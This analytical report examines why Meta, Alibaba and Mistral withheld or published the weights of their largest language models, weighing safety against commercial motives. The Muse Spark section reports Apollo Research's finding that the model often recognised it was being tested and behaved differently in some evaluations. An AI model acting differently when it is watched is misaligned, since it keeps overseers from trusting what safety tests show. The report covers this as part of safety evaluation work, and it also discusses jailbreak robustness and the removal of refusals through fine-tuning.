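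Unlike the firms in the example, many real customers in 2025 did not pick the better deal. Nagle and Yue found that closed models took about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter and 96% of the revenue, although open models scored about 90% as high on a test of graduate-level science. Alibaba's open Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 on two tests at about a tenth of the price, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Among models with similar prices and scores, open ones were used 63% to 88% less than closed ones.

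Nagle and Yue estimate that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching to open models that were both cheaper and better. The figure is shaky because they scaled up results from a service with less than 1% of the market and assumed that customers care only about price and test scores. Customers may have good reasons to pay more, such as reliability, trust in the supplier or the work of switching. These reasons help a developer, because they mean a free model lowers the price of a paid one by less than the example implies.

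A company's own free model may still take more sales from its paid model than a rival's free model would. Demirer and colleagues found that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet models took customers mainly from older Sonnet models and hardly any from other companies. Those were all paid models, so the finding is only suggestive for free ones, but it points to models from the same family as the closest substitutes.

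Demirer and colleagues also found that buyers differ in the way versioning requires. Programmers used models close to the best available, while people who wanted translation or role-play mostly used much weaker ones. *State of AI* (2026), another analysis of OpenRouter data, found a similar division between closed models, used for high-value work, and cheap open ones, used for large volumes of less valuable work. A company that gives away a model good enough for translation may lose few of the programmers who pay for its best one.

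Gillin reports that open models' share of the tokens passing through a service run by Vercel, a web-hosting company, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Their share of revenue probably rose much less. At the average prices Nagle and Yue found in 2025, 56% of the tokens would bring in only about 14% of the money. Prices have changed since, and the best open models are no longer always so cheap. Mozilla puts the leading one at 30% to 60% of the price of the closed models in its comparison.

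Some evidence suggests that open releases force closed developers to cut prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports measurable cuts after each major open release. But prices were already falling quickly, and closed developers also compete with each other, so it is hard to tell how much of any cut an open model caused.

Investors seem to regard open and closed releases differently. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) studied 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025, measuring how US government bond yields changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Relative to their usual trend, yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. The difference held up in most checks, including comparisons with randomly chosen dates, but the rise around open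 releases was less certain.

Bond yields reflect expectations about the whole economy, so these results are weak evidence about whether a company gains by withholding a model. Björkegren suggests several explanations for them, including that open models lead more firms to borrow and invest, or that the release dates coincided with other market news. Share prices would be a more direct test, because investors who expected open models to hurt the sellers of closed ones would sell those companies' shares. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Microsoft, Google and Amazon did worse around open releases than around closed ones. But the estimates were too imprecise to rely on, and for Google and Amazon the difference reversed slightly when Björkegren included the other years.

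### Signs of a safety or a commercial motive

Companies rarely explain all their reasons for withholding a model, and they can have both motives at once. An observer can still check for a few things that would be more likely under one motive than the other.

| What to check | If safety is the main reason | If revenue is the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Risk findings | The developer publishes evidence of a danger before it decides | It publishes none, or only after the decision |
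| Sales | It sells to nobody, or only with checks and monitoring suited to the danger | It sells to almost anyone who pays |
| A rival's open release | It publishes its weights once an equally dangerous model is available | It publishes its weights once an equally useful model is available |
| Licence on published weights | It forbids harmful uses by anyone | It restricts competing hosts or large companies |

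An early risk finding is good evidence that a company withheld its largest model for safety if it also shows that the second-largest model, which the company gives away, is much less dangerous. Selling access through an API proves little about motive by itself, because a developer worried about safety may also choose an API. How the company sells access matters more. If it fears its model could help someone make a weapon, it has reason to check who its customers are and block dangerous requests, even if it loses business.

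The timing of a release also doesn't show whether a developer had withheld its model for safety or for profit. When a rival publishes an equally good model, publishing adds less risk, and the developer can no longer charge as much for access to its own. A developer with either motive is therefore likely to release the weights. Knowing whether it tested the rival's model for dangerous capabilities or only compared scores on coding and mathematics would help distinguish the two motives.

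Licences often ban misuse, and these bans are hard to enforce once the weights have been downloaded, so a ban is weak evidence that the developer was worried about safety. A restriction on hosting is clearer evidence of a commercial concern. But it only shows what the developer was worried about when it published the weights, and the developer may have had other reasons for withholding them earlier.

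A developer may also withhold a model because it is disappointing, as Meta apparently did with Llama 4 Behemoth. So if a company does not sell a model it has withheld, that alone does not show it was being cautious.

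## Why did Meta publish Llama 3.1 405B but never release Llama 4 Behemoth?

On 23 July 2024, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, then its largest language model. Less than nine months later it announced Llama 4 Behemoth, which had nearly five times as many parameters, but never released it. Public information about the reasons comes from a few official statements by Meta and more detailed accounts that anonymous sources gave to newspapers.

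### Llama 3.1 405B and its risk tests

Meta published all three sizes of Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, reports that the largest, a dense model, was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost 50 times the compute used for the largest Llama 2 model. In Meta's tests it did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4. Meta called it the "world's largest and most capable openly available foundation model", according to PhoneArena.

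Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter in favour of open-source AI alongside Llama 3.1 405B, comparing Llama to the free operating system Linux. But he never promised to publish every model. In a 2024 podcast interview, quoted in a TechCrunch story that BusinessGhana reposted, he said Meta would keep a model closed if there were "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and releasing it no longer seemed responsible.

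Meta tested whether Llama 3 would help people plan a chemical or biological attack. Teams of two, some with no scientific training and others with a moderate amount, had six hours to write a fictitious plan, from acquiring the agent to delivering it. The control teams could use only the internet, while the others also had Llama 3, which could search the web, run code and look things up in hundreds of scientific papers. Specialists scored the plans on criteria including accuracy, detail and likelihood of success. Meta found no significant benefit from the model, either overall or for the 405-billion-parameter version alone, and concluded that the release had a low risk of increasing the danger of such attacks.

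To test whether Llama 3.1 405B helps people carry out cyberattacks, Meta recruited 62 volunteers from its staff, half of them experienced in offensive security. Each attempted one simulated hacking challenge with the internet alone, then a similar one with the internet and the model. Neither the experts nor the novices did significantly better with the model. Everyone used the model second, so practice should have raised their scores with it. That makes the result slightly more convincing, as long as the second challenge wasn't harder. Meta also had the model attack a computer by itself. In 23 runs, the model found open network ports but never broke in.

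These were sensible tests of marginal risk, with the open internet as the baseline. But Meta ran them itself. It says it checked that the weapons study was large enough, but its description doesn't give the number of teams. The study also measured written plans, and producing a plan is much easier than building a working weapon.

Some of Meta's other tests compared the two larger models, with mixed results. The 405B model complied with malicious requests to run code 10.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the 70B model. In simulated phishing conversations, the 70B model succeeded in 24% of attempts, compared with 14% for the 405B model.

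### Llama 4 and the claims for Behemoth

Meta previewed Behemoth on 5 April 2025, when it published the two smaller Llama 4 models.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | Published July 2024 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 17 billion | 40 trillion | Published April 2025 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion | 22 trillion | Published April 2025 |
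| Llama 4 Behemoth | Nearly 2 trillion | 288 billion | Over 30 trillion | Never published |

Behemoth was by far the largest Llama model by total parameters, but it used fewer parameters per token than Llama 3.1 405B. A full training run on 30 trillion tokens would have taken only about 40% more compute than the 405B model, which Meta had already released.

Behemoth was still in training when Meta called it the company's most powerful model and "among the world's smartest LLMs". The launch post claimed that it beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests, including MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. Meta also made a broader claim to the best results in mathematics, image and multilingual tests, but only among "non-reasoning models". This excluded models that work through a problem at length before answering, which were then improving fastest in mathematics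 and coding.

Nobody outside Meta could check these scores, and there was some reason for caution about Meta's figures. The launch post advertised Maverick's high score on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, but that score came from an experimental chat version, and the Maverick that people could download ranked much lower. In April 2025, a Meta AI executive also had to deny that the company had trained on test sets (Fortune, 2026).

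Meta said that using Behemoth as a teacher substantially improved the quality of Maverick, a smaller model. The company could therefore get some value from Behemoth without releasing it.

### From "coming up" to abandoned

In January 2025 Zuckerberg told investors that the larger Llama 4 model was "looking good" and that the family's goal was to lead, whereas Llama 3 had aimed only to make open models competitive (quoted in Willison, 2025). In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in an interview published as *Mark Zuckerberg*, that Behemoth was "coming up" and would be Meta's first model at the frontier. He said it was so big that Meta had built new infrastructure just to finish its training, and that the company was still working out how an average developer could use it.

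The first reports of trouble came in May, when the Wall Street Journal wrote that Meta had postponed Behemoth to June and then to "fall or later", as Nusca (2025) relates in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*. Engineers were struggling to improve the model substantially, and senior executives blamed the team that had built the Llama 4 models. Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site, adds that engineers doubted it improved enough on earlier versions to justify a release. Meta did not comment and had never publicly committed to a date.

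On 30 June Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI work into a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and put Alexandr Wang in charge as the company's first chief AI officer. Wang had run Scale AI, a company that labels training data. Fortune (2025) obtained Zuckerberg's memo announcing the change. By 11 July the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis was offering subscribers a "post-mortem" of Behemoth in *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025).

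Three days later the New York Times reported that Wang and a few other senior members of the lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. The report's opening, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Lab Is Discussing Major A.I. Strategy Changes*, attributes this to "two people with knowledge of the matter". According to the summary in Slashdot's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model*, Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed it because of poor internal performance, and the teams working on it stopped running new tests once Meta had announced the lab. The talks were preliminary, and Zuckerberg would have had to approve any change.

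A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company's position on open source was "unchanged", that it had never released everything it developed, and that it expected to keep training both open and closed models. The spokesperson did not comment on a possible move away from Behemoth. Meta had indeed held models back before. In 2024, for example, it described versions of Llama 3 that handled images, video and speech but said they were not ready for release. But Meta had published the largest Llama 3.1 language model, so dropping Behemoth for a closed model would still be a major change. The technology writer M.G. Siegler made the same objection more rudely.

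In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter about Meta's aims published on 30 July, Zuckerberg warned of "novel safety concerns" and said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On an earnings call later that day, an analyst asked him whether his thinking had changed. According to Meta's (2025) transcript, he said it had not particularly changed and that Meta would keep releasing leading open models. He then gave two reasons for withholding some models. Some were becoming too big for most other people to use, so publishing them might mainly help competitors, and models approaching superintelligence would raise different safety concerns. He did not name Behemoth in this answer.

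Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, was not part of the Llama family. When the new lab introduced it in April 2026, the company described it as a complete overhaul of its AI work, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta kept the model closed at first but promised open ones later. In August 2026, Zuckerberg again argued for open-source AI in a 6,500-word essay that Fortune (2026) covered. The clearest statement that Meta dropped Behemoth still comes from Lockwood, an outside observer.

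### Weak performance and difficult training

Poor performance is the best-supported explanation. Two newspapers reported it two months apart, and it fits the delays, which began before the reorganisation. But both reports relied on anonymous sources. The same people may have talked to both papers, and executives who blamed the Llama team had their own reasons to call the model a failure.

This explanation is consistent with Meta's claims in April. A model can beat GPT-4.5 on selected tests and still disappoint people who use it for other work. By the summer, Behemoth also had to compete with newer reasoning models. Zuckerberg wanted Meta to lead the field. Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou write that Meta had already lost its lead in open-weight models to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, so a model that only caught up would not have regained that lead.

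Distillation may also have made the gain look smaller. If Maverick had already learned much of what Behemoth could do, users would have got little more from Behemoth, at a far higher running cost. This is a guess, since Meta published no full comparison after training ended, but it would explain how Behemoth could be useful for training Maverick and still be disappointing as a product.

Meta itself described difficulties with training Behemoth, though it presented them as problems it had solved. After a model learns to predict text, its developer trains it further on example answers and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. In its launch post, Meta called this stage "a significant challenge" for Behemoth. It discarded 95% of the example answers for Behemoth, compared with about half for the smaller models, and rebuilt its reinforcement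 learning system to handle a model with two trillion parameters.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* says Meta chose a dense design over a mixture of experts to keep training stable, and kept post-training simple because more complex reinforcement learning tends to be less stable and harder to scale. Meta reversed both choices for Llama 4, including Behemoth, its largest model yet. This makes the reports that engineers got stuck on Behemoth easier to believe, though it doesn't prove that either change caused the trouble.

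### The cost of running it

In April, Zuckerberg publicly discussed the difficulty of using Behemoth, and in July he discussed the difficulty of using very large models in general. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B needs about 810 gigabytes of memory, and Meta ran it on two machines with eight Nvidia H100 processors each. Behemoth would have needed nearly four terabytes, or at least six such machines. Few companies would have set that up for a model only slightly better than Maverick.

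Meta had little use for such a model in its own products either. Zuckerberg told Patel that people using a consumer assistant would rather have a generally good answer in half a second than wait half a minute for a better one. He also said that Meta builds what it wants for itself and then opens it to others. Behemoth fitted that practice badly, because Meta wanted to run the smaller model distilled from it.

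But running costs alone are a poor reason to withhold a finished model, because the people who download it pay them. Meta had already published a model that didn't fit on one standard machine at full precision, and Moonshot and Alibaba later published models larger than Behemoth. Cost is a better reason when combined with Zuckerberg's remark about competitors. Rival laboratories have enough machines to run a two-trillion-parameter model and could use it to train their own models. Most ordinary developers could not run it, so much of the benefit of publishing it would have gone to Meta's competitors.

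### New leadership and a commercial turn

The reorganisation at the end of June is a better explanation for why Meta gave up on Behemoth than for why it was late, since the model was already late in May. The new lab had a mandate to develop the next generation of models, and its new chief had not built Llama 4. Further repairs to Behemoth would have occupied researchers and computers that the lab could use for its own model. The report that testing stopped after the lab's creation supports this explanation, though it also relies on anonymous sources.

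A commercial motive is also plausible. An opinion column in Advisor Perspectives (2025) read Zuckerberg's July letter as being about Meta's business model as well as safety. Meta expected to spend $66 billion to $72 billion on capital investment in 2025, it had no established business selling AI to companies, and its free models had lost ground to DeepSeek's. The columnist expected Meta to seek its return from a closed consumer assistant built on what it knows about its users.

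This explains a plan to make the next model closed better than it explains why Meta never released Behemoth. A company that withholds a good model for profit would normally sell access to it or put it into its products. Meta could have offered Behemoth through an API, but the lab reportedly discussed replacing it. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, also told investors on the July call that she did not expect generative AI to bring in meaningful revenue in 2025 or 2026, so releasing Behemoth openly would not have immediately threatened a large new source of income. Most likely, the model disappointed, the new leaders preferred to start again, and commercial worries made them less inclined to publish Behemoth.

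### Did Meta hold Behemoth back for safety?

In both his 2024 interview and his July 2025 letter, Zuckerberg left open the possibility of withholding a model for safety reasons. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, took the letter as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back its openness.

Neither statement says that Behemoth had reached such a point. On the earnings call, Zuckerberg connected the new safety concerns with "real superintelligence", and Behemoth was far from that, since his own engineers reportedly thought it was too small an improvement. The timing doesn't fit a safety explanation well either. In April, Meta said it had not yet released Behemoth because the model was still training, and the anonymous accounts of the later delays concern its quality.

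The launch post describes safety testing for Llama 4 only in general terms, such as automated attempts to provoke harmful answers, and gives no risk results for Behemoth. It includes nothing comparable to the weapons and hacking studies that Meta published for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta may have run such studies on Behemoth, but neither its public explanations of the delay nor the newspaper reports mention any finding that the model was dangerous.

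Even if Behemoth was a commercial disappointment, it may still have been unsafe to publish. Such a model can contain a lot of knowledge about biology, and Meta claimed that Behemoth outperformed Claude Sonnet 3.7 on difficult science questions. Anthropic gave its warning about the newer Claude Opus 4 and weapons of mass destruction in May 2025, while Behemoth was running late. Meta's 2024 tests were on an older and probably weaker model, so they could not have settled whether Behemoth posed a similar risk.

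## Why did Meta keep Muse Spark closed and then publish its weights?

Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new lab, in April 2026 without publishing the weights. It reported finding that the model was dangerous, which it never did for Llama 4 Behemoth. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, later gave biological risk as a reason for withholding the weights. In October, Meta published the weights of a version with extra safety training. This is probably the best-documented case since GPT-2 of a developer that gave a safety reason for withholding a model and then released it.

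| Date (2026) | Model | Weights | Meta's rating of chemical and biological risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed | High without safeguards, moderate or lower with them |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | High without safeguards, moderate or lower with them |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Open | Moderate or lower |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder and Wonder Full | Closed | High not ruled out without safeguards, moderate or lower with them |
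| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Open | Within the limits for release, according to Meta |

### Meta's three risk levels

The April and July ratings follow Meta's safety framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which the company updated when it launched Muse Spark. It covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. In each area, Meta lists catastrophic outcomes and the "threat scenarios" that could lead to them. In one scenario, a small group with little or moderate skill learns enough science to carry out complex chemical or biological work. In another, a well-funded group of experts scales up production of a highly destructive agent.

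Meta then gives each model one of three ratings:

- **Moderate or lower:** the model could not contribute substantially to any threat scenario, and Meta can deploy it.
- **High:** deploying the model could contribute substantially to at least one scenario. Meta may deploy it only with safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower.
- **Critical:** merely continuing to develop the model could contribute substantially to a scenario, or the model would make a scenario possible that nothing else does and safeguards cannot fix this. Meta may then continue development only if it can keep the risk at an acceptable level.

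Meta rates a model before adding safeguards, so it can rate a model high and still release it. How good the safeguards must be depends on the kind of release. For a closed model, Meta assumes attackers will try to trick the model with clever prompts (jailbreaks). For open weights, it also has to assume competent attackers will retrain the model. Meta therefore commits to training the model in the dangerous subject before publishing its weights, to estimate how capable anyone could make it in that subject.

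In Meta's example of the standard for biology, a model has to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a set of requests for information that could help someone develop biological weapons. It has to do so at least 40% of the time under each of a range of common attacks. Meta may raise these minimums for riskier models or releases.

A 40% refusal rate gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If every attempt were independent, the model would refuse five in a row only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. But only a company that runs the model can notice repeated attempts and block the user.

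Wang, the chief AI officer, runs the lab that builds the models. He and the director of alignment and risk, who reports to him, also assign the ratings and decide whether the models are safe enough to release.

### What the tests found in April

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* came out on 28 April, almost three weeks after the launch. Meta had tested the model's scientific knowledge, its ability to solve laboratory problems, and its help with the hardest steps in acquiring, producing and delivering a weapon. The model scored well above human experts in biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Meta could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to a threat scenario, and rated it "high".

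Most of Muse Spark's scores were close to those of other leading models. On VCT, one of the biology tests, Muse Spark scored 49.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 49.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.9. Meta also compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on the hardest steps towards a weapon. The best open model scored 56.3 on biological threats, against 50.0 for Muse Spark, and 53.3 on chemical threats, against 66.7 for Muse Spark. Both scored 92.0 on carrying out an attack. The other two open models did much worse in all three areas.

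By Meta's figures, people could already download a rival's model that was about as helpful as Muse Spark with some of the most dangerous steps. Publishing Muse Spark in April might therefore have added little risk in biology, though it might have added more in chemistry. The rival's model would not lower Meta's risk rating for Muse Spark, because Meta's framework covers outcomes that people could not bring about without general-purpose AI, and the rival's model is also general-purpose AI.

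Before the launch, Meta trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and built systems to detect and deter persistent misuse and to monitor users' behaviour over long periods. The resulting product refused 98% of BioTIER requests, compared with 75% for GPT-5.4. But Meta tested the complete system it runs for users, and someone who downloads the weights gets only the model.

Meta did not test the effects of maliciously fine-tuning Muse Spark, because users had no access to the weights. It also postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help experts create new kinds of biological weapon, since people could use it only inside Meta's products. The April report therefore supports Meta's decision to launch a closed model, but it doesn't measure the danger of releasing the weights.

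Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, also examined Muse Spark and found that it recognised that it was being tested more often than any model Apollo had seen before. A model that recognises a test may behave differently and so seem safer than it is. In a follow-up, Meta found that this awareness had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities.

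### Wang's explanation

In early June, Wang publicly linked these findings to the closed weights. He told Bloomberg that the model had triggered high-risk findings early in its training, "particularly around bio risk" (quoted in Telecom Live's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*). At a Bloomberg conference on 4 June, he said that Meta has many ways to reduce such risks in a product, but that it is "much harder to do that when you open-source the model" (Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta’s Muse Spark as an ‘Appetizer’* (2026)).

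His explanation is believable. It matches findings Meta had published more than a month earlier, and the difference it describes between the two kinds of release is real, because two of Meta's main safeguards work only on its own servers. Meta also had less technology to protect than a leading company would. Wang said at the same conference that Muse Spark did not match the best models.

But Meta had been discussing a closed model since the summer of 2025, according to the New York Times, long before it had test results for Muse Spark. Meta also expected to spend $125 billion to $145 billion on capital investment in 2026.

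The risk ratings did not improve over the following months. In June, Meta gave the same ratings to Muse Spark Contemplating, a version in which several AI agents work on a problem together (Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*). In July, it released Muse Spark 1.1 and began selling access through an API. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) again rates chemical and biological risk without safeguards as high, and for the first time Meta could not rule out a high rating for cyberattacks either. The model's score on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, had risen from 65.4 to 92.9. It still solved almost none of the more realistic attack scenarios, scoring 0.5 on a test where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 26.0.

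Refusals improved in Muse Spark 1.1. In one set of jailbreak tests, attacks succeeded against it 0.5% of the time, compared with 25.2% for the original. That made Meta's service safer, but these tests used only prompts and did not alter the weights.

### What changed before October

Meta first published a much smaller model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August. It has 30 billion parameters, and Meta distilled it from a larger Muse model. According to Hugging Face (2026), Meta chose the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. The release fits the safety argument for publishing a small model that falls below the danger threshold and withholding a large one that doesn't.

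That arrangement lasted about two months. Zuckerberg published his long essay in favour of open-source AI in the same month as Glimmer, and Wang said Meta was preparing to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. But Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that when Muse Spark 1.3 came out at the start of September, Meta would not say whether it would publish that version's weights.

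On 15 October Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion total parameters, 42 billion of them active. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives two safety grounds for the release: the model had received additional safety training because its weights would be open, and it had met the release thresholds in the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, as Meta now called its rules. The company referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

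The published model is probably not the one Meta launched in April. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes a newsletter on open models, thinks it is Muse Spark 1.2 with the extra safety training. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), he cites Wang's August announcement and the model's score on a general index of ability, which is only one point below Muse Spark 1.2's. Some observers had suspected that the safety training had badly damaged the newer Muse Spark 1.3, but Lambert considers this much less likely.

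If Lambert is right, Meta called one model too risky to open and then opened a later, probably more capable one. The model had not become weaker, so Meta's grounds for the release have to be the extra training or a change outside Meta.

### Does extra safety training answer the concern?

In June, Wang was concerned that Meta could not protect an open model the way it protects a product. According to a passage of the model card that Lambert quotes, the additional training made the model "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails". This addresses part of the problem. Someone who downloads the model and simply asks for help with a weapon will be refused more often than they would have been by the earlier versions without Meta's filters.

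The training protects much less against someone who fine-tunes the refusals away. Meta recommends software for fine-tuning Muse Spark Open because customers want to adapt it to their own work, and the same software could be used to remove the refusals. This is more expensive than with a small model, but the expense would hardly stop a well-funded group. Meta says the model can run on just two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory. Fine-tuning all of its parameters would take far more hardware.

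Meta could estimate what the model could do for a user who removed its refusals. For its April tests, Meta kept a "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark that had never been trained to refuse. A downloaded model whose refusals someone has removed should be roughly similar. If the helpful-only version of Muse Spark 1.2 would rate high for biology, Muse Spark Open will probably rate high again once a user strips its safeguards, however well it refuses at release.

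Meta could also have met its own requirements by removing dangerous biological knowledge from the model, so that an attacker who overcame the refusals would get little useful information. The one-point drop in general ability is compatible with this, since losing some virology would barely change the score on a general index. An attacker could still train the missing material back in, but would need some expertise to find and choose it. In its announcement, Meta mentions only "strong safeguards" and does not claim to have removed this knowledge.

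The April version of the framework would have required Meta to train the model in biology and to test the safeguards against attackers who retrain it. If the October version kept these requirements, Meta should have the results. The most useful would be the model's scores on the biological tests after it was fine-tuned to comply with requests, compared with the scores of the best Chinese models after the same treatment. The announcement includes no such figures. Its statement that the model met the thresholds is Meta's judgment of its own work, and the public cannot check it without knowing which tests the model passed.

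Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can now find out how easily the model's safeguards can be removed, so outsiders no longer have to rely on Meta for this. Tests of general ability do not measure it. The independent scores that Lambert uses come from the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose index ranks models by how well they perform useful tasks.

### Chinese models and marginal risk

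A better defence of the release is that other developers had already published stronger models. Lambert places Muse Spark Open near DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and behind two other Chinese open models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 (July) and GLM-5.3 (August). Someone looking for the most capable open model to misuse would have had little reason to wait for Meta's.

This defence depends specifically on the models' ability in biology, and a model can be better at programming but worse at virology. In April, two of the three open models in Meta's comparison were far behind Muse Spark on the most dangerous steps. The stronger Chinese models released during the summer have probably caught up, but that is a guess based on their general ability. Meta commits in its framework to testing comparable models from other developers, so it could have made the comparison directly. Meta didn't use this argument in its October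 announcement.

The same Chinese models also gave Meta a commercial reason to publish, because they had already lowered the price it could charge for an older model. Lambert reports that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, so Meta could expect many developers to adopt its model even though it was not the best. The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* reports Meta's claim that the model matches or beats some leading Chinese systems. According to TechCentral.ie, Wang also has a national reason, as he expects open models to dominate the industry and wants their development to be centred in the United States.

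The licence protects Meta's income more than Glimmer's licence does, mainly by requiring businesses with revenue above a set limit to make a separate agreement. Lambert puts the limit at $20 million a month across the whole business, while Financial Express had given $20 million a year. Lambert's figure is probably right, because he was summarising the licence clause by clause. Users must also display "Built with Muse" on their products and accept an acceptable use policy. The conditions extend to the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether a developer may use those outputs to train another model.

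Lambert expects many people to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. If so, the revenue limit may still restrain large cloud companies, which are easy to find and sue.

### Why Muse Wonder is still closed

Three days before it released Muse Spark Open, Meta began selling access to Muse Wonder and the more expensive Wonder Full. Wang called them "true frontier models". He also said that Muse Wonder is larger than the Spark models and costs more to run (The Business Times' *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (2026)). The withheld model is thus both the largest and the most capable in the Muse family, but Meta has not given a parameter count, so nobody outside the company knows how much larger it is.

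Meta could not rule out that Muse Wonder would reach the high threshold for chemical and biological risk without safeguards, but it judged the remaining risk moderate or lower with them. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* summarises this assessment from the model card. Meta promised a full safety report for this model too.

These are almost exactly the ratings that Meta gave Muse Spark in April and Muse Spark 1.1 in July, so the rating alone cannot explain why Meta published Muse Spark's weights but not Muse Wonder's. "High" covers a wide range, from a model that might help an amateur a little to one that would help a great deal, and Wonder could be much higher in that range than Spark. Competitors also did not offer an equally strong open model in October, so publishing Wonder would have added more risk than publishing Spark did.

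Wang has given a general reason. TechCentral.ie, summarising a Bloomberg report, writes that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology "for reasons related to security and performance". Performance is an odd reason to withhold weights, because a model performs the same whoever runs it. Wang may have meant that Meta doesn't want to hand its best work to competitors, the reason Zuckerberg gave investors in July 2025, but the summary doesn't make this clear. The same article mentions a more recent podcast in which Zuckerberg suggested that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret, which does not make Meta's own policy any clearer.

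Meta has a clear commercial reason to keep Muse Wonder closed. It sells the model to developers through an API and offers Wonder Full for $200 a month, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta AI*, and it plans to put Muse Wonder into the paid version of its personal assistant. Meta released Muse Spark Open when customers could already get a better model for free, and just after it had a stronger one to sell.

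The safety explanation for Muse Spark is better supported than any Meta offered for Behemoth, because Meta published the findings and Wang tied them to the decision. The explanation is weaker for Muse Wonder. Meta would strengthen it by showing that Wonder, with its refusals removed, helps an attacker substantially more than the Spark model that anyone can now download.

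## Why did Alibaba and Mistral keep their largest models closed, and why did they open them?

Competition and revenue explain most of Alibaba's and Mistral's decisions to close or open their largest models. Alibaba sold its largest Qwen models only through its own services for more than a year and a half. It published the weights of one in August 2026, then kept the next one closed in November. The French company Mistral withheld its first large model in 2024 and has published some version of every Large model since, under licences that kept changing. Both companies have said much less about danger than Meta, which defended keeping Muse Spark closed by citing test results on biological risk.

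### Alibaba's closed Max models

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | Closed |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max (over 1 trillion parameters) | Closed |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Open |
| April 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open |
| April 2026 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Closed |
| May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max (2.4 trillion parameters) | Open, text only |
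| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max (2.4 trillion parameters) | Closed |
| December 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Open |

At first, Alibaba split its open and closed models by size. Alibaba Cloud introduced Qwen3-Max as the company's largest and most capable model and offered it through an API, while Alibaba published the smaller Qwen3 models, including one with 235 billion parameters.

Five months later, Alibaba published Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion total parameters and 17 billion active ones, and said it performed about as well as Qwen3-Max. According to Alibaba's figures, reported in The Decoder's *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5*, it produced text 8.6 times faster than Qwen3-Max with 32,000 tokens of context and 19 times faster with 256,000. Alibaba also sold a hosted version, Qwen3.5-Plus. A Qwen researcher quoted in Willison's *Qwen3.5* (2026) said this was the same model with a longer context,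 web search and a tool for running code. So in that generation Alibaba charged for services around a model that it also gave away.

That ended around the start of April, when Alibaba launched three closed models within three days, as Jordamøn (2026) recounts in *The open-source runway*. One generated images, one handled several kinds of media, and the third, Qwen3.6-Plus, was built to carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Alibaba had already made the same change with its WAN video models, publishing versions 2.1 and 2.2 but selling 2.5 only through its API. Junyang Lin, the Qwen team's technical lead, had stepped down about a month before the April launches, though it isn't clear that the two were related.

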